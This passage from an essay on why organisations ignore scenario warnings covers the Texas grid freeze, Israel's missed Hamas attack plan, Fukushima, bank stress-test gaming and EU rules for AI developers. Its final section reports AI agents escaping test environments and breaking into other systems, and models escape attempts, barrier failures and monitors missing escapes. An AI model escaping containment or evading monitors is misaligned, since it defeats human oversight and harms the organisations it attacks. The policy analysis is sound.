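The figures in the second row aren't quite comparable, because ERCOT's scenario treated low wind separately, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. ERCOT predicted demand roughly correctly but badly underestimated how many power stations would freeze. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports an average loss of 34,000 megawatts over more than two days, nearly half of the winter's peak demand.

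ERCOT had based its estimate of outages on past winters, in which most plant breakdowns were unrelated, but a deep freeze disables many plants at once. T&D World reports that weather directly caused 54 per cent of the outages at the worst moment, and another 12 per cent came from limits on fuel, much of it gas that had stopped flowing in the cold. The 2011 inquiry had described both problems, but ERCOT used the demand from 2011 in its scenario and left out the main lesson about supply.

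Money is the obvious explanation for the owners' inaction, but it is incomplete. During the crisis the wholesale price stood at its legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, so a 500-megawatt plant that ran for three days would have produced electricity worth

500 × 72 × $9,000 = $324 million

which would pay for a great deal of insulation. An owner who expected such a freeze once a decade should have wanted to be ready for it. Perhaps owners thought it would be rarer than that, or doubted they could get gas even if their own pipes stayed warm. Many also believed they were ready. About four fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures that the plants were supposedly designed to withstand.

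In the spring after the February storm, ERCOT (2021) told Congress that it had not yet discussed with its stakeholders whether to make that storm the most severe cold it studied or to study something worse.

### The Hamas attack plan

Israeli intelligence had Hamas's own plan for the attack of 7 October 2023. It learned of an early version in 2018 and obtained a detailed one in 2022, which it code-named "Jericho Wall". Bergman and Goldman, in *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, describe a document of about 40 pages that gave no date for the attack. Under the plan, Hamas would open with rockets, use drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and send gunmen across on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider to seize towns and the headquarters of the division guarding Gaza. Hamas did all this on 7 October, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251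 hostages.

According to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, Brigadier General Yaron Finkelman told a General Staff meeting in July 2022 to prepare for war on the basis of the plan, but nobody carried out the order. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* says that the Operations Directorate discussed the plan only twice that year. In November the regional command devoted one page of a document of about 60 pages to the idea of a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid".

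The command's own worst case was a much smaller attack. Zitun reports that it allowed for about 70 attackers crossing at two points, while Ynet gives several dozen attackers and six to eight points. Around 5,000 attackers came. Senior officers thought the captured plan described an attack that Hamas hoped to be capable of one day but could not yet carry out. They also ranked Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah above Gaza, and rockets from Gaza above an invasion, according to the army's inquiry into its own assumptions, as summarised in The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. The army trusted its border fence and moved troops elsewhere, although it had built the fence for riots and small incursions.

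In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had spent a day rehearsing something very like the plan, but a colonel dismissed the warning. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an e-mail in which a sergeant known as V insisted, shortly before the attack, that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". One senior officer replied to V's warnings that it sounded imaginary.

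Zitun reports that the army's inquiry found nobody at any level had detected a sign of the attack in advance. Hanauer and Connell, of an American defence research institute, conclude that junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm repeatedly and their superiors ignored them. These findings can both be nearly true, because V warned that Hamas was able and determined to carry out the plan, but apparently no one predicted that it would do so on that Saturday.

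The army did not think it needed to know the date of an attack far ahead, because it assumed its intelligence would warn it in time to send reinforcements. But the Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas had already come close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, and that Israel learned of all three occasions only during the war.

Much of the knowledge also didn't reach the people who could have acted on it in time. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard of the plan after the war began, though he had previously run both military intelligence and the command responsible for Gaza. Some officers who read the 2022 version didn't know about the one from 2018. Ynet's sources think commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had realised Hamas had been working on the plan for five years.

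In the last weeks before the war, the army even set up red teams, groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. They reported at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas did not want a war. Hanauer and Connell list the lack of structured analytic techniques among the causes of the failure, but the army did use one such technique, red teaming, without reaching a different conclusion.

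According to Israel National News, a committee of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman concluded in November 2025 that the army had not lacked information, and listed a failure to engage with the plan among six causes. Another retired general, Roni Numa, was still investigating in July 2026 why the army misread plans that Numa said "were placed at our doorstep".

### Where people did act

*Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (National Academies, 2014) compares what happened at the five nuclear plants on the coast that the 2011 tsunami struck. The wave at Onagawa, north of Fukushima, was about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi, but the plant was almost undamaged. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above the sea, although the company expected a tsunami of only about 3 metres when it chose the site around 1970. A retired executive, Yanosuke Hirai, had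 argued for much higher ground, with the tsunami of 869 in mind. The earthquake lowered the land by a metre and the wave reached about 13 metres, so the site was only just high enough. TEPCO, by contrast, had cut away most of a 35-metre bluff at Fukushima to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater.

Tokai 2, a plant south of Fukushima, is better evidence for the value of scenarios than Onagawa, which mainly shows the value of a generous margin. In 2007 the local prefecture published a new estimate of tsunami heights, and the plant's owner responded by raising the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The tsunami reached 5.4 metres, so it would have overtopped the old wall if the owner had waited three years for a second opinion. Workers hadn't finished sealing the raised wall, so water got in and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other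 two kept the reactor cool. Acting on the scenario took only a modest building job and prevented at least serious trouble, and perhaps a meltdown.

El Paso Electric, a Texas utility outside the state's main grid, winterised its plants after 2011 and kept nearly all of its customers supplied in 2021. It could also draw on power from the western states and had milder weather, so winterising explains only part of why it did better than the main grid.

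Officials acted on only part of the plan that came out of the Hurricane Pam exercise. In July 2004 more than 300 of them gathered in Louisiana to plan for this imaginary hurricane, which floods New Orleans, kills 67,000 people and strands hundreds of thousands. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. In *Hurricane Pam*, the US Senate committee that investigated the response describes how state planners first asked the federal emergency agency (FEMA) for money in 2000. FEMA eventually spent more than $1.5 million, but it postponed a follow-up session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) adds that cutbacks led planners to drop evacuation and simulate a milder storm than they had intended. When a session on transport finally took place, a month before Katrina,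 participants agreed to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm, but nobody arranged them. Other parts of the draft plan worked. Rescuers used its idea of dropping people on the nearest high ground, and doctors used its staging areas to treat survivors when hospitals were full. Some of those rescued then waited for days on dry ground without food or water, because no transport came to take them on.

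### Why nothing followed

Doubt about a scenario's likelihood explains only some of these failures. It was central at TEPCO and in Israel, where managers and generals thought the scenario far-fetched. In Texas, however, the scenario had already happened ten years earlier, and in Louisiana almost every official accepted that a great hurricane would flood New Orleans some day. Those responsible in both states believed the scenario and still didn't prepare properly, so a more persuasive one wouldn't have helped much.

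Some organisations had no one with both the duty to act and the money to do so. The federal investigators who wrote the Texas advice owned no power stations. The Louisiana planners knew they needed buses but could not hire them. TEPCO doesn't fit this explanation, since the people who saw the calculation could have had a wall built. Israel fits it only partly, because the army had the troops but their overall commander had not heard of the plan.

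Outside Texas, the organisations also had competing warnings. TEPCO was worried about earthquake shaking, and Israel about rockets and Iran. FEMA had moved staff to homeland security after the attacks of September 2001. Each of these worries was reasonable, which makes this explanation awkward, because an organisation can't put every danger first and those that take warnings seriously will have the most dangers to rank.

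The closest thing to a common cause is the lack of a workable trigger, meaning an event or date that obliges someone to act. TEPCO had none, and Texas waited for owners to volunteer. The Israeli army's trigger was a warning from its own intelligence, but that warning depended on the same analysts who had misjudged Hamas. The Louisiana planners set the clearest trigger, 50 hours before landfall, but there were no buses to send when the time came. Shell's refinery managers in 1972 had no trigger and little desire for one. The overruled wargames are a different kind of failure, because an umpire had to reject the result openly.

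### How many warnings came to nothing?

The investigators in these cases already knew which warning had come true. Judging whether people were foolish to ignore it requires knowing how many equally serious warnings they received that did not come true, and nobody seems to have counted them for any of these organisations.

There were certainly some false alarms. Japanese seismologists had warned since 1976 that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo, at any time. Parliament passed a special law and the government spent heavily on monitoring, but by 2011 the earthquake had still not come. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its reserves because it expected a war. The war did not break out until October, when Israel's leaders were slower to react. On the night before the 2023 attack, Israeli agents noticed that Hamas members were activating Israeli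 SIM cards. They discounted this partly because they had seen something similar a year earlier and nothing had followed, according to an inquiry by Israel's domestic security service reported by Michigan Public (2025).

That last example also shows how hard it is to count false alarms. The earlier signal came in the autumn of 2022, around the time that Hamas nearly launched the invasion and then postponed it, so it may well have been a true alarm that the agents recorded as false. The argument that warnings are clear only in hindsight is weakest for Texas, where severe freezes had disrupted the grid in 1989 and 2011 and the advice was the same both times.

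Even a long list of false alarms doesn't settle whether people should have acted. That depends on whether

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the scenario comes true, q is the chance that the precaution works, L is the loss it would prevent and c is its cost. TEPCO's case can be worked through roughly. The forecast gave a 20 per cent chance of a large earthquake somewhere along the trench in 30 years. Suppose a quarter of such earthquakes would threaten the plant, which makes 5 per cent, and suppose a sceptical manager gives the forecast only one chance in ten of being right, which makes 0.5 per cent. Take the 13.3 trillion yen of damages as the loss. A seawall with an even chance of working would then be worth

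0.005 × 0.5 × 13.3 trillion = about 33 billion yen

or roughly what it might have cost. So a sceptic could reasonably have hesitated over the wall. But suppose watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost 5 billion yen and had one chance in four of working (both figures are invented). They would have been worth about 17 billion, more than three times their price.

If TEPCO had received 200 separate warnings as doubtful as this one, about 199 would not have come true over the 30 years. Buying the doors and the generator for all 200 would still have saved more than it cost. The Israeli army faced a harder choice, because it would have had to take soldiers from other borders where it also expected an attack and keep them on the Gaza border for as long as the plan existed.

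## What happens to scenario exercises when regulators require them?

A legal duty can supply the trigger that TEPCO and the Texas plant owners lacked, because a regulator can set a deadline and penalise anyone who misses it. But it also gives organisations a reason to prefer some answers to others, because the results of a compulsory exercise can have consequences that those of a voluntary one do not. A bank that projects terrible losses in a compulsory exercise, for example, may have to cut its dividend.

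### What a duty gets done

American banks have to send the Federal Reserve detailed figures on what they own and have lent. Barr (2025), a governor and former head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, says in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that these data have helped supervisors understand how banks are connected. Every bank also faces the same scenario, so a weak bank can't choose an easier one, and investors can compare the results.

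Directors take notice too, at least when dividends are at stake. Until 2020 the Federal Reserve could block a bank's payouts because its planning was poor, even if the bank had enough capital to survive the scenario. The Fed rejected Citigroup's plan for this reason in 2014, and Citigroup passed the following year after overhauling its planning.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve gave up that power and tied capital requirements more closely to the stress test results. Each large bank now needs a *stress capital buffer* on top of its minimum capital. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio under the scenario plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank above the floor has $1 trillion of such assets, taking 0.1 percentage points off the projected fall lowers its capital requirement by $1 billion. The bank can do that by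 taking less risk, or it can look for a way to lower the projection without reducing its risks.

### How European banks changed their models

Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, examined whether 50 European banks, which run the official scenario through their own models, had adjusted those models between the tests of 2014 and 2016 to keep projected losses down. The models are private, but the European Banking Authority publishes each bank's projected loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year. Niepmann and Stebunovs, two economists at the Federal Reserve, used these to work out roughly what each model must look like, adapting the method that Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara had used in their 2017 back-test of the 2014 results. Their equation is

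log(l ÷ (1 − l)) = α + β × F

where l is the projected loss rate, F combines a country's economic growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario, and β is how strongly the bank's losses respond to them. The term α allows some banks to have higher losses than others whatever the economy does.

With a model for each bank and year, the researchers could estimate what a bank would have projected in 2016 if it had kept its 2014 model. For example, a hypothetical bank might project losses of €5 billion in 2014. Its 2014 model, applied to its 2016 loans and the 2016 scenario, gives €7 billion, but the bank reports €5.5 billion because it has changed the model. The published rise of €0.5 billion therefore combines a €2 billion increase from the loans and scenario with a €1.5 billion reduction from the new model.

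The real banks tended to do the same. Those whose projected losses would have risen most under their old models made the model changes that lowered projected losses most. Keeping the 2014 models would have raised projected losses in the 2016 adverse scenario by an average of 2.8 per cent of a bank's core capital, and by 12 per cent for the 20 banks that benefited most from the changes.

Banks improve their models all the time, so a change isn't suspicious in itself. However, the 2014 models projected lower losses than the 2016 models for the loans and scenario of 2014, while the 2016 models projected lower losses for those of 2016. Changes in the riskiness of the banks' loans didn't explain this. When the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose new models had reduced projected losses most, but so did the price of insurance against those banks defaulting. If investors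 had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends.

This may not be simple cheating. The models predicted losses about as well in 2016 as in 2014, or slightly better, and the banks that had underestimated their losses most in 2014 tended to raise their estimates. Part of the pattern may also be a statistical artefact, because the estimate of what the old model would have projected in 2016 enters both sides of the comparison. If that estimate is too high by chance, the loans and scenario seem to have added more to projected losses than they did, and the new model seems to have taken more away. Such an error wouldn't explain the reaction of investors, though.

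Results can also be biased when the supervisor runs the models, as in the United States. Bird and colleagues found in a 2015 study, cited by Niepmann and Stebunovs, that the Federal Reserve appeared to skew its projections upwards to support large banks and downwards to discipline poorly capitalised ones.

### Secrecy or disclosure?

Banks that can't change the regulator's model can still change what they own to suit it, if they know how it works. Leitner and Williams analyse this problem in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their theory, a bank chooses whether to make a risky investment, and the regulator assesses the investment with an imperfect model. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank will exploit its mistakes, but if the regulator keeps it secret, the bank may turn down a good investment for fear of failing the test.

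Suppose the model underestimates the risk of lending on warehouses and overestimates the risk of lending to small manufacturers. Banks that can see the model will lend too much on warehouses. Banks that can't see it may avoid both kinds of loan, including sound loans to manufacturers that the economy needs. Leitner and Williams show that the regulator can reduce this excess caution by making a secret test easier to pass. Some disclosure can still be best, depending on how much banks like risk and how costly capital shortfalls are. Under this theory, neither side of the American dispute is right in every case.

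That dispute reached court in December 2024, when banking associations sued the Federal Reserve over the secrecy of its models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the full models, with their equations and coefficients. It also proposed inviting comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1.

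In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, the staff memo behind the proposal, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue that a rule should be open to challenge if it can cost a bank billions. They add that academics and analysts might find mistakes in the models, and that banks could plan their lending better if they knew how much capital each kind of loan would require. They also concede that disclosure could create a "model monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same model, and could delay updates while risks build up wherever the model is lenient.

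Barr answers that publishing the models amounts to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". Banks had already gamed the test with much less information. In the late 2010s some bought options that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The options were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the options were short-term, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them as the economy got worse, at prices that would soon have become prohibitive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but a bank that can see the whole model can look for many more such tricks.

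Barr's larger worry in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) is how the proposals would affect the test over several years. Banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and say nothing about mistakes in their favour, so the test could weaken every year even if regulators respond honestly to the comments. The slow process could also leave the models out of date, as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

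Both sides accept the same figures for the effect on capital. The staff recalculated the 2024 and 2025 tests with the proposed models. New treatments of loan, trading and operational losses reduced the projected fall in banks' capital ratios by about 1.1 percentage points on average, and a new model of banks' revenue added back 0.7 points. With a small change for securities, the average fall went from 2.1 to 1.8 points, and the staff regard the effect on requirements as negligible. Barr thinks the reductions will last but the offset from the revenue model may not, because that model relies partly on the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

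### A scenario the banks can work out for themselves

The scenarios also became more predictable. The Federal Reserve had already published guides for unemployment and house prices, and the proposal added seven more. Under one of them, share prices fall by 50 per cent plus half of the previous year's percentage change, up to an extra 10 points. If shares have risen 16 per cent, they fall by 58 per cent in the scenario, and if they have fallen 16 per cent, they fall by 42 per cent. Anyone could calculate this from public share prices before the Federal Reserve announced it.

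Such a formula helps because it makes the test harsher after a boom without anyone needing the courage to make it so. Borio and colleagues wanted something similar for credit and property prices. But other guides fix the direction of a risk. In the main scenario, the ten-year government bond yield must fall by 1 to 3 percentage points. Falling rates would have made Silicon Valley Bank's bonds look like a strength. The 2026 test also included a shock with sharply rising rates, but only for banks with large trading businesses.

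Publishing scenarios early caused a more immediate problem. The Federal Reserve released its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025, but the test used banks' balance sheets from the end of December. Cook (2026), another governor, warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this gave banks "a window to change their answers", for example by reshuffling their securities for a few weeks. In later years, the proposal would use balance sheets from the end of September, before the scenarios come out. For 2026, the Federal Reserve approved scenarios much like the proposed ones and voted in February to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, so a better result could not lower a bank's buffer. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because freezing the buffers meant ignoring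 up-to-date information about the banks.

In the June results, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since the reform of 2020. The banks may have become safer, but they may also have adjusted their balance sheets in the autumn, before the vote to freeze the buffers. Barr says that changes to the models also made this test milder. The aggregate results alone can't separate these explanations.

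The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, with Barr dissenting. They closely follow the proposal, as 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. From 2028, each bank's capital buffer will depend on the average of its last two stress test results. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the worse one will count. The Federal Reserve expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level. It also opened a consultation on how to model banks' non-interest income, which is part of the revenue estimate that Barr distrusts.

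The new rules therefore rely on an untested prediction that disclosure will improve criticism enough to outweigh the gaming. Researchers can check this after a few rounds by looking at whether banks have moved towards the assets for which the published models project the smallest losses.

### Plans that nobody could carry out

Banks game stress tests because the results matter to them. When a regulator checks only that a document exists, an organisation can comply with much less effort. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some emergency plans "fantasy documents". These plans describe how an organisation would control a disaster that it has little or no experience of controlling, and they serve mainly to persuade outsiders that experts are in charge. Clarke doesn't think the writers are usually lying. They take something they know how to do, such as cleaning up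 a small oil spill, and assume that the same methods will work on a large spill if they use more boats.

One of Clarke's examples is the oil industry's plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, which contained a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled somewhat more than that, and the barge meant to carry the clean-up equipment was out of service.

BP's response plan for the Gulf of Mexico is a good test of the idea, because BP filed it in 2009, ten years after Clarke's book and a year before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. American law required the plan, which ran to almost 600 pages, and the federal regulator approved it. The plan listed walruses among the wildlife to protect, though none live in the Gulf, and named as an adviser a turtle expert who had died in 2005. The presidential commission on the disaster reported that four other oil companies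 had almost identical plans, three of which also listed walruses.

The scenario in BP's spill response plan was surprisingly good. It included a blowout at an exploration well releasing 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the 62,000 barrels a day that government scientists later estimated the Deepwater Horizon well released at first. But the plan overestimated the response, listing a recovery capacity of nearly 500,000 barrels a day for BP's contractors. The well leaked for 87 days and released about 4.9 million barrels by the government's estimate. Skimming ships collected about 3 per cent of that, or roughly 150,000 barrels, which is less than a third of the recovery listed in the plan for a single day.

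The official way of counting capacity helps to explain the gap. Regulators credited each skimmer with 20 per cent of the amount its pump could handle in 24 hours. A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counted as

1,000 × 24 × 0.2 = 4,800 barrels a day

whether or not it could find that much oil. On the open sea, oil spreads into thin, broken patches, and a ship spends much of its time looking for the next one. BP could satisfy the formula by adding up enough pumps. It had no tested way of quickly stopping a leak a mile below the surface, and had to improvise until a cap finally held in July.

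BP's plan fits Clarke's description well, though it had some use, because the contracts behind it brought ships and equipment to the Gulf. It met the tests for coverage and, for the size of the leak, severity. But the scenario changed little about what BP could do, and the approval process didn't require anyone to check whether it had. A regulator could have learned more by asking the contractors to recover floating test material in ordinary waves than by reading the plan's other 500 pages.

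The European electricity scenarios that the Commission found superficial look like a milder case of the same problem. The Federal Reserve has some experience of it too, and in 2025 it proposed to stop requiring banks to send supporting documents with part of their stress-test data. The change would cut more than 10,000 pages per bank on average. The staff said that supervisors no longer needed much of this material to assess banks' submissions.

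### When a scenario raises the bill

Regulators have also tried letting companies' own scenarios directly affect how much capital they must hold, but later reversed this. *Operational risk* is the risk of loss from failed systems, mistakes, fraud, lawsuits and outside events such as fires. In 2004 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, allowed large banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for this risk. The models had to use scenarios as well as past losses, because the worst operational losses are so rare that there are few records of them. A bank had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in a year so bad that it should occur only once in 1,000 years.

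A bank's capital requirement could depend heavily on one estimate made in a workshop. Suppose a bank must hold enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in 1,000, and its ordinary operational losses exceed £500 million that often. A manager then adds a scenario in which a rogue trader loses £2 billion. If the manager thinks this could happen once in 500 years, the bank needs at least £2 billion of capital, because a loss that large is more likely than the standard allows. If the manager says once in 2,000 years, the requirement might rise only to about £600 million. No record could show which estimate is right, and everyone in the workshop knows that the second requires less capital.

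In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the models, and in 2017 it agreed on a replacement. Its stated objections were that the models were too complex and that banks' methods varied too much to compare their results, so it didn't need to prove that banks had been skewing their answers. Under the new standard, a formula sets the capital requirement based on a bank's size and income and, in some countries, its past losses. Banks still write operational scenarios for their own use, but these no longer feed directly into the formula.

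The new standard is harder to game but less sensitive to risk. Two banks with the same income and past losses need the same capital, even if one of them lets a single trader both make trades and check them. Barr accepts a similar loss of sensitivity in the alternative to the Federal Reserve's reform. That alternative would cut the link between stress tests and capital and set the buffers by a fixed rule. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called that approach poor policy and a retreat from transparency, Banking Dive reports.

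### Exercises that nobody can fail

Exploratory scenarios are meant to keep the learning and remove the incentive to pass. The Bank of England has used them for longer than the Federal Reserve has. In 2017 it asked large banks to work through seven years of weak growth, very low interest rates and stronger competition from technology firms. The banks thought they could cope by cutting costs, without changing strategy much. The Bank of England was less sure, and warned that new competitors might disrupt them more, and sooner, than they expected. No bank had to hold more capital because of the exercise, so the Bank of England could simply publish its disagreement.

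In 2023–24 the Bank ran a system-wide exercise in which about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms said how they would react to the same sudden market shock. The Bank compared their answers and found that some were incompatible. Several funds planned to raise cash by borrowing from banks against government bonds, but the banks did not intend to lend as much as the funds were counting on. Each firm's plan could look sensible in its own stress test, because the mismatch appeared only when the plans were compared. Borio and colleagues had criticised ordinary stress tests for leaving out such interactions. The Bank later drew on the results when it consulted on making that lending market more resilient, which is some evidence of uptake.

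A second exercise covers private markets, where funds lend to and invest in companies outside the stock exchange. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) points out that these markets have never been through a broad economic slump at their present size. In the scenario, share prices fall by 35 per cent, inflation reaches 7 per cent and the British economy shrinks by 4 per cent, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). More than 40 firms are taking part in two rounds, and they must describe their reactions as well as their losses. The Bank issued the scenario only in June 2026, so it is too early to judge what the exercise has achieved.

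The Federal Reserve has explored scenarios of high inflation in a weak economy and of the failure of large firms that owe banks money. In 2024 it tested the largest banks against market shocks that included the collapse of five big hedge funds, and projected losses of $70 billion to $85 billion. It concluded that the banks had material exposure to hedge funds but could withstand the shocks. This finding is useful, but there is no public sign that any bank reduced its exposure because of it. Cook has asked for more exercises of this kind.

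Reverse stress tests go further in removing the chance to pass, because the bank has to assume it has failed. British regulators have required them since 2010. A firm must identify what would make its business unviable, and take precautions if it finds the risk unacceptable. The method suits a business with an unusual weakness. A team that started from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and asked how it could happen would fairly quickly have identified rising interest rates and departing depositors as causes, whatever the official scenario was.

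Banks don't normally publish their reverse tests, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests lead to a change. The Bank of England published one of its own in August 2020, during the pandemic. The Bank found that the loss of output would have to be about twice as large as it then expected, with unemployment at around 15 per cent, before banks used up as much capital as in its previous stress test. A result like this is easy to use because people can debate how likely 15 per cent unemployment is without having to trust a pass-or-fail verdict.

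Managers can have reasons to want a comfortable result even when no capital requirement depends on it. Silicon Valley Bank had its own model of how rising interest rates would affect its value, and its directors had set a limit on that effect. No capital requirement depended on the result. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that when the model showed the bank breaching the limit, managers changed the model in April 2022 to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. The change made the risk look smaller, although the bank still owned the same bonds.

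## What scenarios must AI developers write, and have they covered the failures seen so far?

Developers of the most advanced AI models are the latest organisations to write scenarios for a regulator, having started under European rules in August 2025. Within a year, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The European rules already listed the general danger, but they were less clear about models that a company is only testing, and the danger arose during testing.

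### The Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties are binding, but the Act doesn't set out how to assess a risk and doesn't require written scenarios.

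The scenarios come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under that chapter. Signing is voluntary, and the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A company that does so has less idea than a signatory of what the regulator will accept. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused.

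The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

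### Following one risk through the Code

Suppose an invented developer is about to release a model that works as an agent. Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, it first compiles a list of risks. Appendix 1.4 specifies four that every signatory must include:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
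- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer also has to look for other risks, using incident reports and a catalogue of possible causes. The catalogue already includes models that evade human oversight and models that collude with one another.

Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes scenarios for loss of control, such as one in which an agent under test finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers. Measure 3.3 then calls for risk modelling, which starts from the scenarios and works out how the harm could come about. For this harm to happen, the agent has to try to get out, the barrier around the test has to fail, and the people monitoring the test have to miss it.

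Under Measure 3.4 the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Suppose it runs a million tests a year, the agent tries to get out in one test in 10,000, the barrier fails in one attempt in 100, and the monitors miss half of the escapes. The expected number of unnoticed escapes a year is

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5

or one every two years. The developer doesn't have to calculate anything like this, because the Code also accepts a verbal score such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

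The calculation also assumes that the 100 attempts a year are independent, with each agent having to find its own way out. If agents can share what they learn, the first one to find a hole can show it to all the others, and the barrier may then fail nearly every time.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. It must already have defined measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explained how it uses them to make this decision. It must also add a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model, the model may improve later, or somebody may get round the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the developer from developing, selling or using the model until it has dealt with the problem.

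The scenario about the escaped agent may have very little influence on this decision. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, but they need not refer to the risk estimate. The developer has to take the scenario analysis into account, but it could still decide mainly on the model's test scores.

### What Measure 2.2 leaves open

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which gives developers little guidance on either. One developer could write three scenarios of a line each and another could write fifty of ten pages each, and both could argue that they had complied. The difference matters because a short list of broad scenarios will match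 many incidents by luck.

The Code also doesn't specify who writes the scenarios. It normally requires outside evaluators to take part in testing the model, but not in writing the scenarios. A signatory can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by giving risk assessment to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. That removes one conflict of interest, though the executive still works for the company that wants to release the model.

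No one has to check after an incident whether it was among the scenarios, though some other provisions have related requirements. A report on a serious incident must include an analysis of its causes, and developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss casts doubt on them. The safety margin must allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which someone would have to measure first. Developers must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a risk acceptable would no longer hold. These conditions could serve as the kind of trigger TEPCO lacked, if they are specific enough for someone to notice when they occur.

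There is a reasonable case for leaving all this open, because requiring a fixed number of scenarios in a fixed format might have produced near-identical documents, like the oil companies' spill plans. But the public can't check how developers use this freedom. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a full report on each model, including the results of the risk modelling. Everyone else gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

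### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on the same companies, but neither law requires developers to write scenarios. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as signed) |
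|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 |
| Written scenarios | "Appropriate" ones for each systemic risk | Not required | Not required |
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, summary to the public where needed | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

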